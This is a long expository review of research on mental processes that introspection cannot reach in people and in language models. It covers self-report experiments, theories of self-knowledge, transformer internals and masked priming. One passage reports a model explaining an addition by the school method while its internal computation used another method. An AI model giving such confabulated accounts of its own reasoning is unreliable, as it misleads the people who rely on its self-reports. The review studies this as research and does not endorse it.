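# Knowledge of Mental and Neural Processes That Cannot Be Introspected, in Brains and Artificial Networks

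## Processes that introspection does not reach and the evidence available about them

People can report what they see, believe and decide, but they can observe very little of the processing that produces any of it. Researchers have found a similar gap in artificial neural networks, some of which can now answer questions about how they reached a conclusion. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have developed ways to investigate this hidden processing without relying on what the person or system reports about it.

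Recognising a face is a familiar case. A woman who meets an old colleague on a station platform knows almost at once who he is. If a friend asks how she knew, she may mention his eyes or his walk. But she cannot observe the operations that turned a pattern of light into a name, or tell whether his eyes or his walk played any part in them. A language model (a program that produces text one fragment at a time) offers a close parallel. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their tracing of its internal computation pointed to a different method, with one pathway approximating the sum while another worked out the last digit.

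In both cases the person is aware of the correct result, the name or the sum, but not of the process that produced it. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson based their argument in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) on this distinction. They quoted earlier researchers, including George Miller, who held that people are conscious of the results of thinking, not of the thinking itself. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their own attitudes and present sensations with near certainty, and doubted only that people can observe what causes them.

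Whether something counts as a product or as part of a process depends on how finely one divides the process into steps. Someone who does long division on paper can report a dozen intermediate figures, each of which is the product of one step and a part of the whole process. But she cannot report how she knew that seven eights are fifty-six. So the useful question is usually which stages of a process a person can report.

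A self-report is anything a person or model says about its own states or processes, whatever the basis. Introspection is self-report that depends on access to the state in question, so a guess from one's behaviour or from general knowledge does not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) adds that introspection concerns only one's own mind, and only its present or very recent states. Many philosophers credit people with privileged access to some of these states, meaning access that an outside observer given the same inputs and outputs lacks. Privileged access does not guarantee accuracy. The philosopher Crispin Wright compared one version of it to having one's turn at a kaleidoscope. Nobody else can see the pattern, but a bystander who knows how the toy works may be right about its symmetry when the viewer is wrong.

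### Three ways for a report to fail

Some mental states, such as those in the early stages of vision and the detection of speech sounds, never reach whatever produces a person's reports. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, describe evidence of this separation in judgments of slope. People who estimate a hill's slope in words tend to overestimate it, and joggers' estimates rise after a long run. When the same people set a tilting board by hand to match the hill, they are accurate whether or not they are tired. The difficulty of putting a slope into words might explain part of the gap, but it would not explain why fatigue changes only the verbal estimate. The information that guides the hand does not seem to supply that estimate. Wilson and Dunn contrast this kind of inaccessibility with Freud's repression, in which a motive keeps a thought out of awareness and the thought can in principle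 return, whereas introspection cannot overcome a limit set by the mind's architecture.

In other cases the state reaches the reporting system but goes unreported, perhaps because the person is ashamed of an attitude or because nobody asked. This is a constant problem in research on racial prejudice. Questionnaire answers correlate only weakly with speeded tests of association, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to tell whether respondents don't know their attitudes or prefer not to report them. It is also disputed whether the speeded tests measure attitudes at all. Similarly, a developer can train a language model to decline questions about itself, and its refusals are then not evidence about what it could have reported.

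A confabulation is a false account of one's own states or reasons, given with no intent to deceive. The model's claim that it carried the 1 fits this definition. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, while separately learning its own method of adding, with nothing forcing the explanation to match the method.

These failures call for different remedies. Anonymity or a reward for candour may reveal an attitude that someone is withholding, but it won't reveal a process she has no access to. The failures also combine when someone without access to a process is politely pressed to explain herself. She will often give an explanation, which can sound exactly like an observation.

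### Three accounts of self-knowledge

How far a self-report can be trusted depends on how people form it. Philosophers disagree about how they do so, and three of their accounts make different predictions about errors in self-reports.

David Armstrong and William Lycan held that the mind monitors itself through something like an inner sense. On their view, a mechanism scans some of the brain's states and produces a second-order representation of them. Armstrong insisted that a pain and the awareness of that pain are two states joined by a causal link, which can break. The account therefore predicts that the mechanism, like any detector, will miss some states, register others that are absent, and do worse when the signal is weak. It also allows self-knowledge to fail while a person's understanding of other people stays intact, or the reverse. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who defend a monitoring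 mechanism of this kind, claimed to find both patterns. They argued that autistic people do poorly on tests of what others believe but describe their own mental states well in autobiographies, and that people with schizophrenia reason well about minds but lose track of their own thoughts and actions. This would be strong evidence if it held, but an autobiography is a weak test of monitoring because the writer can reconstruct a state of mind instead of detecting it.

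Sydney Shoemaker doubted that self-knowledge depends on an inner detector. If it did, he reasoned, a rational person could lose it entirely, as people lose their sight. She might then have good evidence that it is raining and good evidence, from her own behaviour, that she does not believe it is raining, and would sincerely assert both. Shoemaker thought nobody with a rational grasp of belief could do that.

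In *How we know our own minds*, Peter Carruthers (2009) argues that people learn their own attitudes by inference, using the same capacity they use to work out what others think. The evidence includes their circumstances and behaviour, and also inner speech and mental images, which Carruthers accepts that people can introspect. A person therefore has more evidence than an onlooker but interprets it in the same way. If he is right, someone with misleading evidence about her own conduct should reach the conclusion a bystander would reach from it, and it need not feel to her like an inference. Her advantage should also shrink as the bystander learns more of what she knows, so Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants with outside observers is directly relevant to the account.

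Alex Byrne's account has people look outward. Asked whether she believes that it will rain, a person thinks about the weather. Byrne puts this as a rule:

If P, believe that you believe that P.

Following the rule requires accepting P, and anyone who accepts P believes it, so the conclusion that one believes P is true even when P is false, as when someone is mistaken about the weather. The account therefore predicts that people report their present beliefs with high accuracy. It predicts trouble when people answer a question about their own mental state by answering a question about the world whose answer does not depend on that state. For example, a person who is asked "How did you add those numbers?" and considers how one adds numbers will describe the school method, which is a correct way to add but possibly not the one she used. A person who settles what she thinks by considering the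 matter afresh may also make up her mind on the spot, and her answer is then weak evidence of her state a minute earlier.

A single account need not cover every mental state. Byrne's rule fits belief well, but monitoring seems to better explain how people know about a dull ache, and inference how they know their motives. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that what people call introspection is a shifting mixture of processes, not a single faculty. The accuracy of self-reports about one kind of state therefore does not show that reports about another kind are accurate.

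The choice matters a good deal for language models. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that inferential self-knowledge is easier for a model to have than the monitoring kind, which claims of introspection usually suggest. They require both privileged access and second-order representations for the monitoring kind. Dependence on internal states is not enough to show introspection, because all of a model's outputs depend on them. For example, a model that labels a review as hostile uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but this would not normally be called introspection.

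### What, how and in which material

The claim that a method "reveals the process" is ambiguous. The usual way to clarify it is to use a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr made in *Vision* (1982) between three levels of explanation for an information-processing system.

- The computational level states what the system computes and why. For an adding machine, this is the function that takes 36 and 59 to 95.
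- The algorithmic level states how: in what form the system represents the numbers, and by which steps it gets from input to output. Carrying the 1 is one algorithm for addition. Combining a rough total with an exact last digit is another.
- The implementation level states what physically carries out the steps, such as gears, transistors or neurons.

Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many materials can run the same algorithm. A complete record of correct sums would therefore not show which method produced them, and even a complete wiring diagram might not show it until someone worked out what the parts represent. Most disputes about hidden mental processes concern the algorithm. In the addition case, the model described the function correctly but the algorithm incorrectly.

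At the lowest level, an artificial network runs on computer chips, but researchers seldom care about those. They usually start from the network's arithmetic, which plays roughly the part that neurons and their connections play in a brain.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their design determines what an investigator can record and change. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turns each one into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen.

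The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. In most designs a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "it" can take up something from the noun it refers to. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes what has collected at a single position. If x is the residual stream entering a layer at some position, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer does this:

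u = x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

new x = u + MLP(u)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer and position for a given input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change from one input to the next.

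A researcher with access to the model can read every activation exactly and repeat a run with a single number altered, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But this access does not automatically let the researcher understand the model. Lindsey and colleagues note that individual artificial neurons tend to serve several unrelated functions, possibly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Anthropic describes the strategies that a model learns in training as inscrutable to its developers.

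The design also affects self-report. When a model explains a sum it has already given, it generates each token of the explanation in a new pass through the layers. Attention lets that pass use states from the earlier positions where the model did the addition, though each layer can read only what entered that same layer at those positions. Information about the computation can therefore reach the explanation, but the addition example suggests that training did not lead the model to use it in this instance.

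### Four kinds of evidence

The idea of hidden mental processing predates these tools. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. In his account, the visual system infers the most likely cause of the signals from the eye, and the perceiver is aware only of the conclusion. For example, pressing a finger on the outer corner of a closed eye makes a patch of light appear towards the nose, where a real light would have to be to strike that part of the retina. The patch stays there even when the perceiver knows that the finger is causing it. Much nineteenth-century psychology nonetheless relied on trained introspection. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, considers that work mainly of historical interest, apart from its studies of perception and of how sensation varies with the stimulus. The American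 psychologist Karl Lashley (1923), in *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness II*, gave introspection a more limited role. He required a physical account of consciousness to satisfy conditions set by subjective evidence, and compared introspection to a preliminary survey that objective measurement must follow.

Investigators still use self-reports to decide what to look for, and often they have no other guide. To check the reports, they can examine behaviour, record internal activity, or intervene by changing an internal state to see what depends on it. Recording can show that a property is decodable, meaning that an outside reader can recover it from internal activity, but the system itself may not use that property. Similarly, a passer-by can judge a car's speed from its engine noise, though the noise does not help drive the wheels. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat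 their diagrams of a model's computation as hypotheses and test them by suppressing or swapping parts of the computation.

Interventions can also mislead, because a strong enough one can put a brain or network into a state it never enters in ordinary use. The effect then shows what the system can do in that state, which may differ from what it normally does. The table gives the strongest conclusion that each kind of evidence supports on its own.

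| Evidence | Strongest conclusion it supports alone | What it leaves open | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person or model gives this account of itself when someone asks in this way | Whether the account is true, and whether it rests on access, inference or imitation | None securely; it can suggest an algorithm to test |
| Behaviour | The system responds to this difference between inputs, and any algorithm that could not produce the observed pattern is wrong | Which of the remaining algorithms the system uses | Computational, with limits on the algorithmic |
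| Recording | Activity at this place and time carries information about this property | Whether the system uses that information | Implementation, with candidates for the algorithm's representations |
| Intervention | Changing this internal state changes the output under the tested conditions | What the state represents, and whether it plays the same part in ordinary use | Implementation, with a causal test of a proposed algorithm |

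## Asking people how they decided and checking their answers

An investigator can check a person's account of a decision by controlling something that went into it. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Vary one factor at random and keep everything else the same. The factor might be an item's position on a table or a sentence in a job application.
2. Measure its effect by comparing people's choices or ratings between the versions.
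3. Ask the participants for their reasons, first with an open question and then with a direct one about the factor.
4. Compare their answers with the measured effect.
5. Describe the situation to people who took no part in it, ask them what effect the factor would have, and see whether they do as well as the participants.

Investigators often don't compare people's answers with observers' guesses, and without that comparison an accurate answer shows little. A driver who says she stopped because the light turned red is right, but anyone who knows the rules of the road could have said the same. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guesses of observers who have only a general description of the stimulus and the response.

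### Stockings, cords and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson ran one of their best-known tests under the guise of a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it. Differences in knit or weave could not explain the preference, because there were none. A shopper who called the rightmost pair smoother might still have been reporting a real impression, if coming to that pair last made it seem smoother, but she would have been wrong about the cause.

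The psychologist Norman Maier's two-cord problem, published in 1931, tests whether people can report how they solved a problem. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, and explained it with remarks such as "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third credited the moving cord.

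Even those participants may not have observed the moving cord's effect. Maier first gave some people another hint that he had found to be useless, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord had not.

The comparison with outsiders comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her a superb academic record, said she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant in four ways and then reported how each of these five details had influenced each rating. The outsiders never saw a file, and answered questions such as how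 much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

The table gives correlations across the five details. A value of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
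| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

On the intelligence rating, the participants were very accurate, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the measured effects. Both groups did badly on the other three ratings, and in much the same way.

### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants and observers used the same theories about what causes what. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He has probably asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies were not there. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light, and others are assumptions common in a culture or patterns that a person has noticed in her own life. When none of these applies, people may choose a cause that resembles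 its effect.

Many of the theories are correct, so reports based on them are often correct too. People broadly agree about which facts indicate intelligence, which would explain the accuracy in the first row of the table. Nobody cites where stockings were placed as a reason for thinking them well made, because position does not seem like such a reason.

The theory also predicts that people will name plausible factors that had no effect. In another of their studies, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it made nearly the same prediction.

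Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists seem to be an exception, because they can report with some accuracy how they weigh evidence. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals were remembering their training. Nisbett and Wilson recommended also asking an expert which weights she was taught, or which weights a colleague uses. Her report of her own weights would count as self-knowledge only to the extent that it was more accurate than those answers.

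### What a group average leaves open

In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the theory was close to unfalsifiable, because its defenders could attribute any accurate report to a causal theory that happened to be right. The comparison with observers partly answers this, since participants who were more accurate than the observers would count against the theory. Smith and Miller also criticised the use of separate groups. A woman who read about the spilt coffee never saw the file without it, so to report its effect she had to imagine how she would otherwise have judged the applicant, which is harder than remembering what she thought.

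Another problem is that something that changes a group's average may not have caused each member's choice. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" before a word-association task, expecting this to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10% to 20%. So if 100 students see a cue, about 20 give the target word, and about 10 of those would have given it without the cue. A student who says she thought of Tide because her mother uses it may well be one of those 10.

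Nisbett and Wilson used the same subtraction to estimate how many students each cue had influenced, then divided the number who reported an influence by that estimate. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, because for some words no students reported an influence, and for others far more reported one than the estimated number influenced. Many of the reports must have been wrong, but this comparison can't identify which ones.

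The applicant experiment has a similar weakness. Each correlation in the table compares averages at only five points, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The low correlations are therefore too imprecise to show that the reports had no accuracy. Averages can also hide accurate individuals. Suppose that spilling coffee makes half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and that everyone reports this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the analysis would not detect the accurate reports.

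Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But their own predictions about which factors would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

The stockings study survives most of these criticisms because the pairs had no real differences for anyone to cite. It is good evidence that people can miss a strong influence on their choice, but much weaker evidence that they have no access to any of their reasons.

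### What people can put into words

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to and how the investigator asks about it. In their model, people can report the contents of short-term memory, which holds the few items they are attending to. Some of those items also enter long-term memory, and people can sometimes retrieve them later. People cannot report anything they never attended to, although they can guess at it.

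This would explain why someone doing long division can report her intermediate figures but not how she recalled a multiplication fact. She attends to the figures, while the fact simply comes to mind. With practice, a person can carry out more of the steps without attending to each one, so an expert may be able to report less about a task than a beginner can.

On this view, Nisbett and Wilson asked participants for information they had never attended to, so they had to infer it. Most of the data still stand, but the conclusion is narrower. The view needs one qualification, because nearly all the students in the word-association study could recall the word pairs. They had attended to the cues, but apparently not to the cues' effect on their answers.

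Ericsson and Simon also distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. A person who thinks aloud puts into words what she is already attending to, which may slow her down a little. If she has to explain each step, she must look for reasons she was not attending to, and this can change how she does the task. In one study they cite, teenagers took a reasoning test made up of figures. Those who had to say aloud how the figures were alike or different did better than those who told themselves silently, but took longer. In another study, clinical psychologists who were asked to explain their judgments as they made them took two or three times as long as they did in silence.

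The wording of a question matters as well. A participant can answer yes to "Did you use a subgoal?" without remembering anything. Her report is more convincing if she describes a particular subgoal unprompted and it fits both the problem and the moves she made. If she is asked "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session, she may theorise, for example by generalising from a few trials, working through one again, or describing how a person ought to do the tasks.

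### Thinking aloud and looking back

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested how well this advice works. They had 24 students solve anagrams, add three three-digit numbers, choose the better of two gambles and complete visual patterns. Each student did one task in silence and another while thinking aloud. On the other two, they solved each problem silently and then reported the thoughts that had led to the answer.

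Thinking aloud changed accuracy in two of the four tasks. It raised the share of correct choices between gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered the share of correct sums by 14. It also slowed the students, by 22% on the gambles and 44% on the anagrams. Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud could interfere with the sums, which put a heavy load on short-term memory, but should not have affected the gambles. The theory also gave some reason to expect a change in the pattern task, where students had to turn pictures into words, but Russo and colleagues found no reliable change. They concluded that researchers cannot yet use theory to identify the tasks in which thinking aloud is harmless, and should check by including a group that works silently.

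The reports that students gave afterwards had other faults. Students who looked back with only their own answer in front of them made fewer statements than those who thought aloud, from 25% fewer on addition problems to 74% fewer on the pattern task, which suggests that they had forgotten a good deal. When students could see the original problem again, they seem to have invented steps. On addition problems they reported an average of 5.2 early steps per problem, compared with 3.6 from the students who thought aloud. They had probably reworked part of the sum and mistaken the result for a memory. This is not certain, because the comparison relies on thinking aloud being an accurate record, and thinking aloud had changed how students performed on addition problems.

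Russo and colleagues still thought that no other method gave as much insight into a process as a person's spoken thoughts. They advised investigators to accept slower answers and some gaps in the report if that left the task itself undisturbed.

### Explanations that the experimenter knows to be false

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to show that an individual person's explanation was false. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph. Participants did not notice most of these swaps, and they explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as earrings, which could not have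 been a reason for choosing the other face. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely explain a choice without access to the real reason, but it doesn't show that their explanations are equally baseless when nobody has swapped the photograph. A participant who looks at the photograph while she talks may be describing what she now likes about it. The effect may also depend on weak preferences, which are possible here because two faces can be almost equally attractive. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, joke that the choice between cake and death is one of the last where economists can safely assume stable preferences.

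The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied a more extreme case, in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In these patients, each hemisphere receives only what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. They asked him to point to matching pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

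The experimenters knew that the snow had prompted the choice of the shovel, and that the hemisphere giving the explanation had not seen the snow. P.S. was therefore confabulating, without apparent hesitation. Gazzaniga proposed that everyone's left hemisphere, not only that of such patients, contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of the person's behaviour. The split-brain cases are less direct evidence about people in general, because they come from a few people with a history of severe epilepsy, and because in an intact brain the speaking hemisphere often does have the missing information.

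### Estimating one's own response times

People usually explain their reasons in words, and these explanations can be plausible but wrong. In *Limits on Introspection*, Corallo and colleagues (2008) instead asked participants to estimate how long they had spent on each trial of a standard laboratory task, right after completing it. The researchers could then compare each estimate with the actual time. They also analysed the estimates as if they were response times, using techniques such as the additive-factors method, a way to infer stages of processing from how different influences on response time combine.

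When participants had one task to do, their estimates followed the actual times closely. The researchers then gave them two tasks in quick succession. People respond late to the second signal in this situation, and the usual explanation is that some central stage of processing can deal with only one task at a time. The participants' estimates included none of this delay. The participants seem to have counted only the time when central processing was available for the task.

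A general inability to judge short times does not easily explain this, because people made the same kind of estimate accurately for a single task. This difference also means that an investigator cannot assume people's reports will be as accurate in a harder condition as in an easy one.

### Reported weights and fitted weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied people's reasons for their choices with a method that measures influences separately for each person. Their American participants made 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films. A table described the two options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants reported how much each attribute had counted in their choices.

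The researchers then worked out how much each attribute had actually counted. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives home A the value

V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₉x₉(A)

Here x₁(A) is home A's score on the first attribute, w₁ is the weight the person gives that attribute, and so on. She values home B in the same way and tends to choose the home with the higher total. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for her 100 choices. The researchers also fitted models of three shortcuts, which can be combined: going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute she considers, and noticing only which home is better on each attribute.

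Only 40% of participants used the standard model without shortcuts. Morris and colleagues argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone decided this way.

The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

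Observers in a separate group each saw all of one participant's choices and estimated the weights behind them, with a bonus for accuracy. They had much better information than the observers in the 1977 experiment, who had only a description of the situation, but the participants' reports still correlated better with the fitted weights than the observers' estimates did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, the participants were aware of something about how they had chosen.

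It is less clear that they found it out by introspection. Someone who knows from experience that she hates small homes could infer that size mattered to her, and Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that private facts like this could give a person an advantage over observers. If such inferences explained the result, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have given more accurate reports, and observers with a similar background to the participant should have done better than other observers. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern, though they accept that this does not rule out the explanation.

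The task also made self-knowledge fairly easy, because it listed the attributes and the instructions told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A person who decides early on to go by size has that rule in mind, and Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that she can report it. None of the nine attributes was like the position of the stockings, which shoppers did not regard as a reason for their choice.

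In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgments of his particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson had studied this effect by showing students a film of a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the cold version disliked his accent and appearance, and many insisted that these had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike his accent and appearance. In the 2025 study, people's reports of how much the biases had influenced them correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the actual influence. People therefore had some awareness of the biases' effects, but their reports accounted for only about 9% to 20% of the variation.

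These results make part of the 1977 conclusion look too strong. Nisbett and Wilson held that even correct reports come from causal theories and never from introspective awareness. That is difficult to reconcile with participants describing how they decided more accurately than observers who could see every choice they made. Nisbett and Wilson's warning about influences that do not look like reasons has held up better. *Worth the Weight* applies the same method of fitted weights to language models' reports about their own choices.

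### Rules for asking and checking

- Ask what the person noticed, considered or intended on a particular occasion. She may also be able to report how much she cared about each feature of a deliberate choice. Do not rely on her to explain how she recognised something, or to detect an effect of order or position.
- Ask while she is doing the task, or within seconds of a short one. If she thinks aloud, tell her not to explain herself, and have another group work in silence. If she reports afterwards, keep the original problem out of sight so that she does not solve it again.
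- Put the open question first. A direct question reveals what the investigator suspects, and she may agree because it sounds plausible.
- Compare her answer with an effect measured over many of her own choices. If only groups are available, draw a conclusion about the group and not about her.
- Compare it also with the guesses of observers who have seen the same information, and with what she expected to do before she began.
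- Do not treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Morris and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more insightful did not report their choices more accurately.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a manager can tell how much a candidate's university affects her shortlisting. The manager could choose one application from each of 100 pairs of invented applications, which vary in university, experience and layout. Beforehand she writes down how much weight she intends to give each factor, and afterwards how much she thinks she gave it. A colleague looks through her choices and estimates the weights she used.

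If the university had a large effect and the manager reports a small one, she may be unaware of the effect or unwilling to admit it. An anonymous version of the test would help show which. If her later report is closer to the fitted weights than both her original plan and her colleague's estimate, neither her prior beliefs about herself nor the pattern of her choices easily explains its accuracy, which would be reasonable evidence that she has privileged access to how she chose.

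## Showing that a stimulus was processed without awareness

The shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings could see where every pair lay but did not notice that position affected their choice. Psychologists have also made a stronger claim, that a stimulus can affect people who did not perceive it at all. To support this claim, an experimenter has to show that the stimulus changed some response and that the person was not aware of the stimulus. Showing a change in a response is fairly easy, but researchers have disagreed since the late nineteenth century about how to show that someone was unaware.

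### A masked priming experiment

Most of this research uses masked priming. The experimenter flashes a stimulus (the prime) very briefly, hides it with another stimulus (the mask), and measures how the prime affects the response to a visible target. In a classic experiment published in 2003, Dirk Vorberg and colleagues used arrows, and the mask was also the target. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, repeated it with some changes. A trial in their version went like this:

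1. A fixation cross appears for 700 milliseconds (ms).
2. A small black arrow, the prime, appears above or below the cross for 12.5 ms. It points left or right.
3. Between 12.5 and 75 ms after the prime first appeared, a larger arrow appears in the same place for 125 ms. It has a cutout that fits around the prime's outline, which makes the prime hard to see.
4. The participant presses a key as fast as she can to say which way the larger arrow points.

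People usually respond faster when the two arrows point the same way (a congruent trial) than when they point in opposite directions (an incongruent trial). The difference in average response time is the priming effect. It is an indirect measure because the participant answers a question about the large arrow, and the experimenter infers from her speed that the small arrow affected her.

In other blocks, the participant sees the same sequence and has to say which way the small arrow pointed, without time pressure. This forced choice is a direct measure, and someone guessing will be right half the time. Another direct measure is a visibility rating, often on the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale, whose lowest point is "no experience".

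The direct and indirect measures must concern the same feature of the prime. In a 1998 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, participants judged whether a visible number was larger or smaller than five. They responded faster when the prime, a hidden number shown just before it, was on the same side of five. To check awareness, the experimenters asked participants to detect the hidden numbers and to tell them apart from random letters. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) points out that neither task required participants to judge whether the hidden number was larger or smaller than five, the distinction that produced the priming.

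Even when researchers ask about the right feature, the answers may not measure whether participants saw it. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, describe a participant who has to say whether a prime was a square or a diamond. She might notice that squares cause a flicker at one spot on the screen and answer correctly without seeing any shape.

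### Putting both measures on one scale

Researchers cannot directly compare a percentage of correct answers with a number of milliseconds, so they convert both into d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure of how well responses separate two kinds of trial. This measure comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each prime gives the observer some internal evidence about its direction, and that the amount varies randomly from trial to trial. The evidence from left-pointing and right-pointing primes then forms two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

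To calculate it, count the answer "right" as a hit if the prime pointed right and as a false alarm if it pointed left. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 55% of the curve lies below the point 0.126 standard deviations above its centre, so z(0.55) is 0.126. By symmetry, z(0.45) is −0.126. A participant with 55% hits and 45% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 0.25. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart.

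A preference for one answer does not affect d′. Someone who likes to answer "right" might have 70% hits and 61% false alarms. The preference gives her many more hits, but her d′ is still about 0.25.

Researchers can use a median split to put the priming effect on the same scale. They label a response "fast" if it is faster than the participant's median response time. A fast response counts as a hit on a congruent trial and as a false alarm on an incongruent trial. If 110 of 200 congruent responses and 90 of 200 incongruent ones are fast, the hit rate is 55%, the false-alarm rate is 45%, and d′ is again 0.25.

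The split discards information about how fast each response was. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide the difference between the average response times by the standard deviation of the response times. If that standard deviation is 100 ms, a 25-ms priming effect gives a d′ of 0.25. The split may lose little in practice, since Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.93 between their participants' raw and converted priming effects.

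### Why two significance tests are not enough

For decades, researchers usually based their case for unconscious processing on two separate tests. If participants' forced choices about the prime (the direct measure) were not significantly better than chance and the priming effect (the indirect measure) was significant, researchers concluded that participants had processed the prime unconsciously. But this pattern does not show that the indirect measure was more sensitive than the direct one.

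Suppose that 20 people all have a d′ of exactly 0.1 in both tasks. In the direct task, this means 52% correct answers. If each person does 50 trials, an average of 52% is only about 1.3 standard errors above chance, which is not significant. In the indirect task, if response times again have a standard deviation of 100 ms, a d′ of 0.1 is a 10-ms priming effect. If each person does 400 trials, this effect is about 4.5 standard errors above zero, which is highly significant. By the traditional argument, these people would have shown unconscious perception, even though the tasks differ only in the number of trials. With 400 trials each in the direct task, their 52% would have been about 3.6 standard errors above chance.

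Weak awareness tests like this one are common. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) cites a combined analysis of 67 experiments on whether people searching a display know that it has appeared before. None of the experiments had found significant awareness, but the pooled data showed a small, reliable amount. On average, the tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

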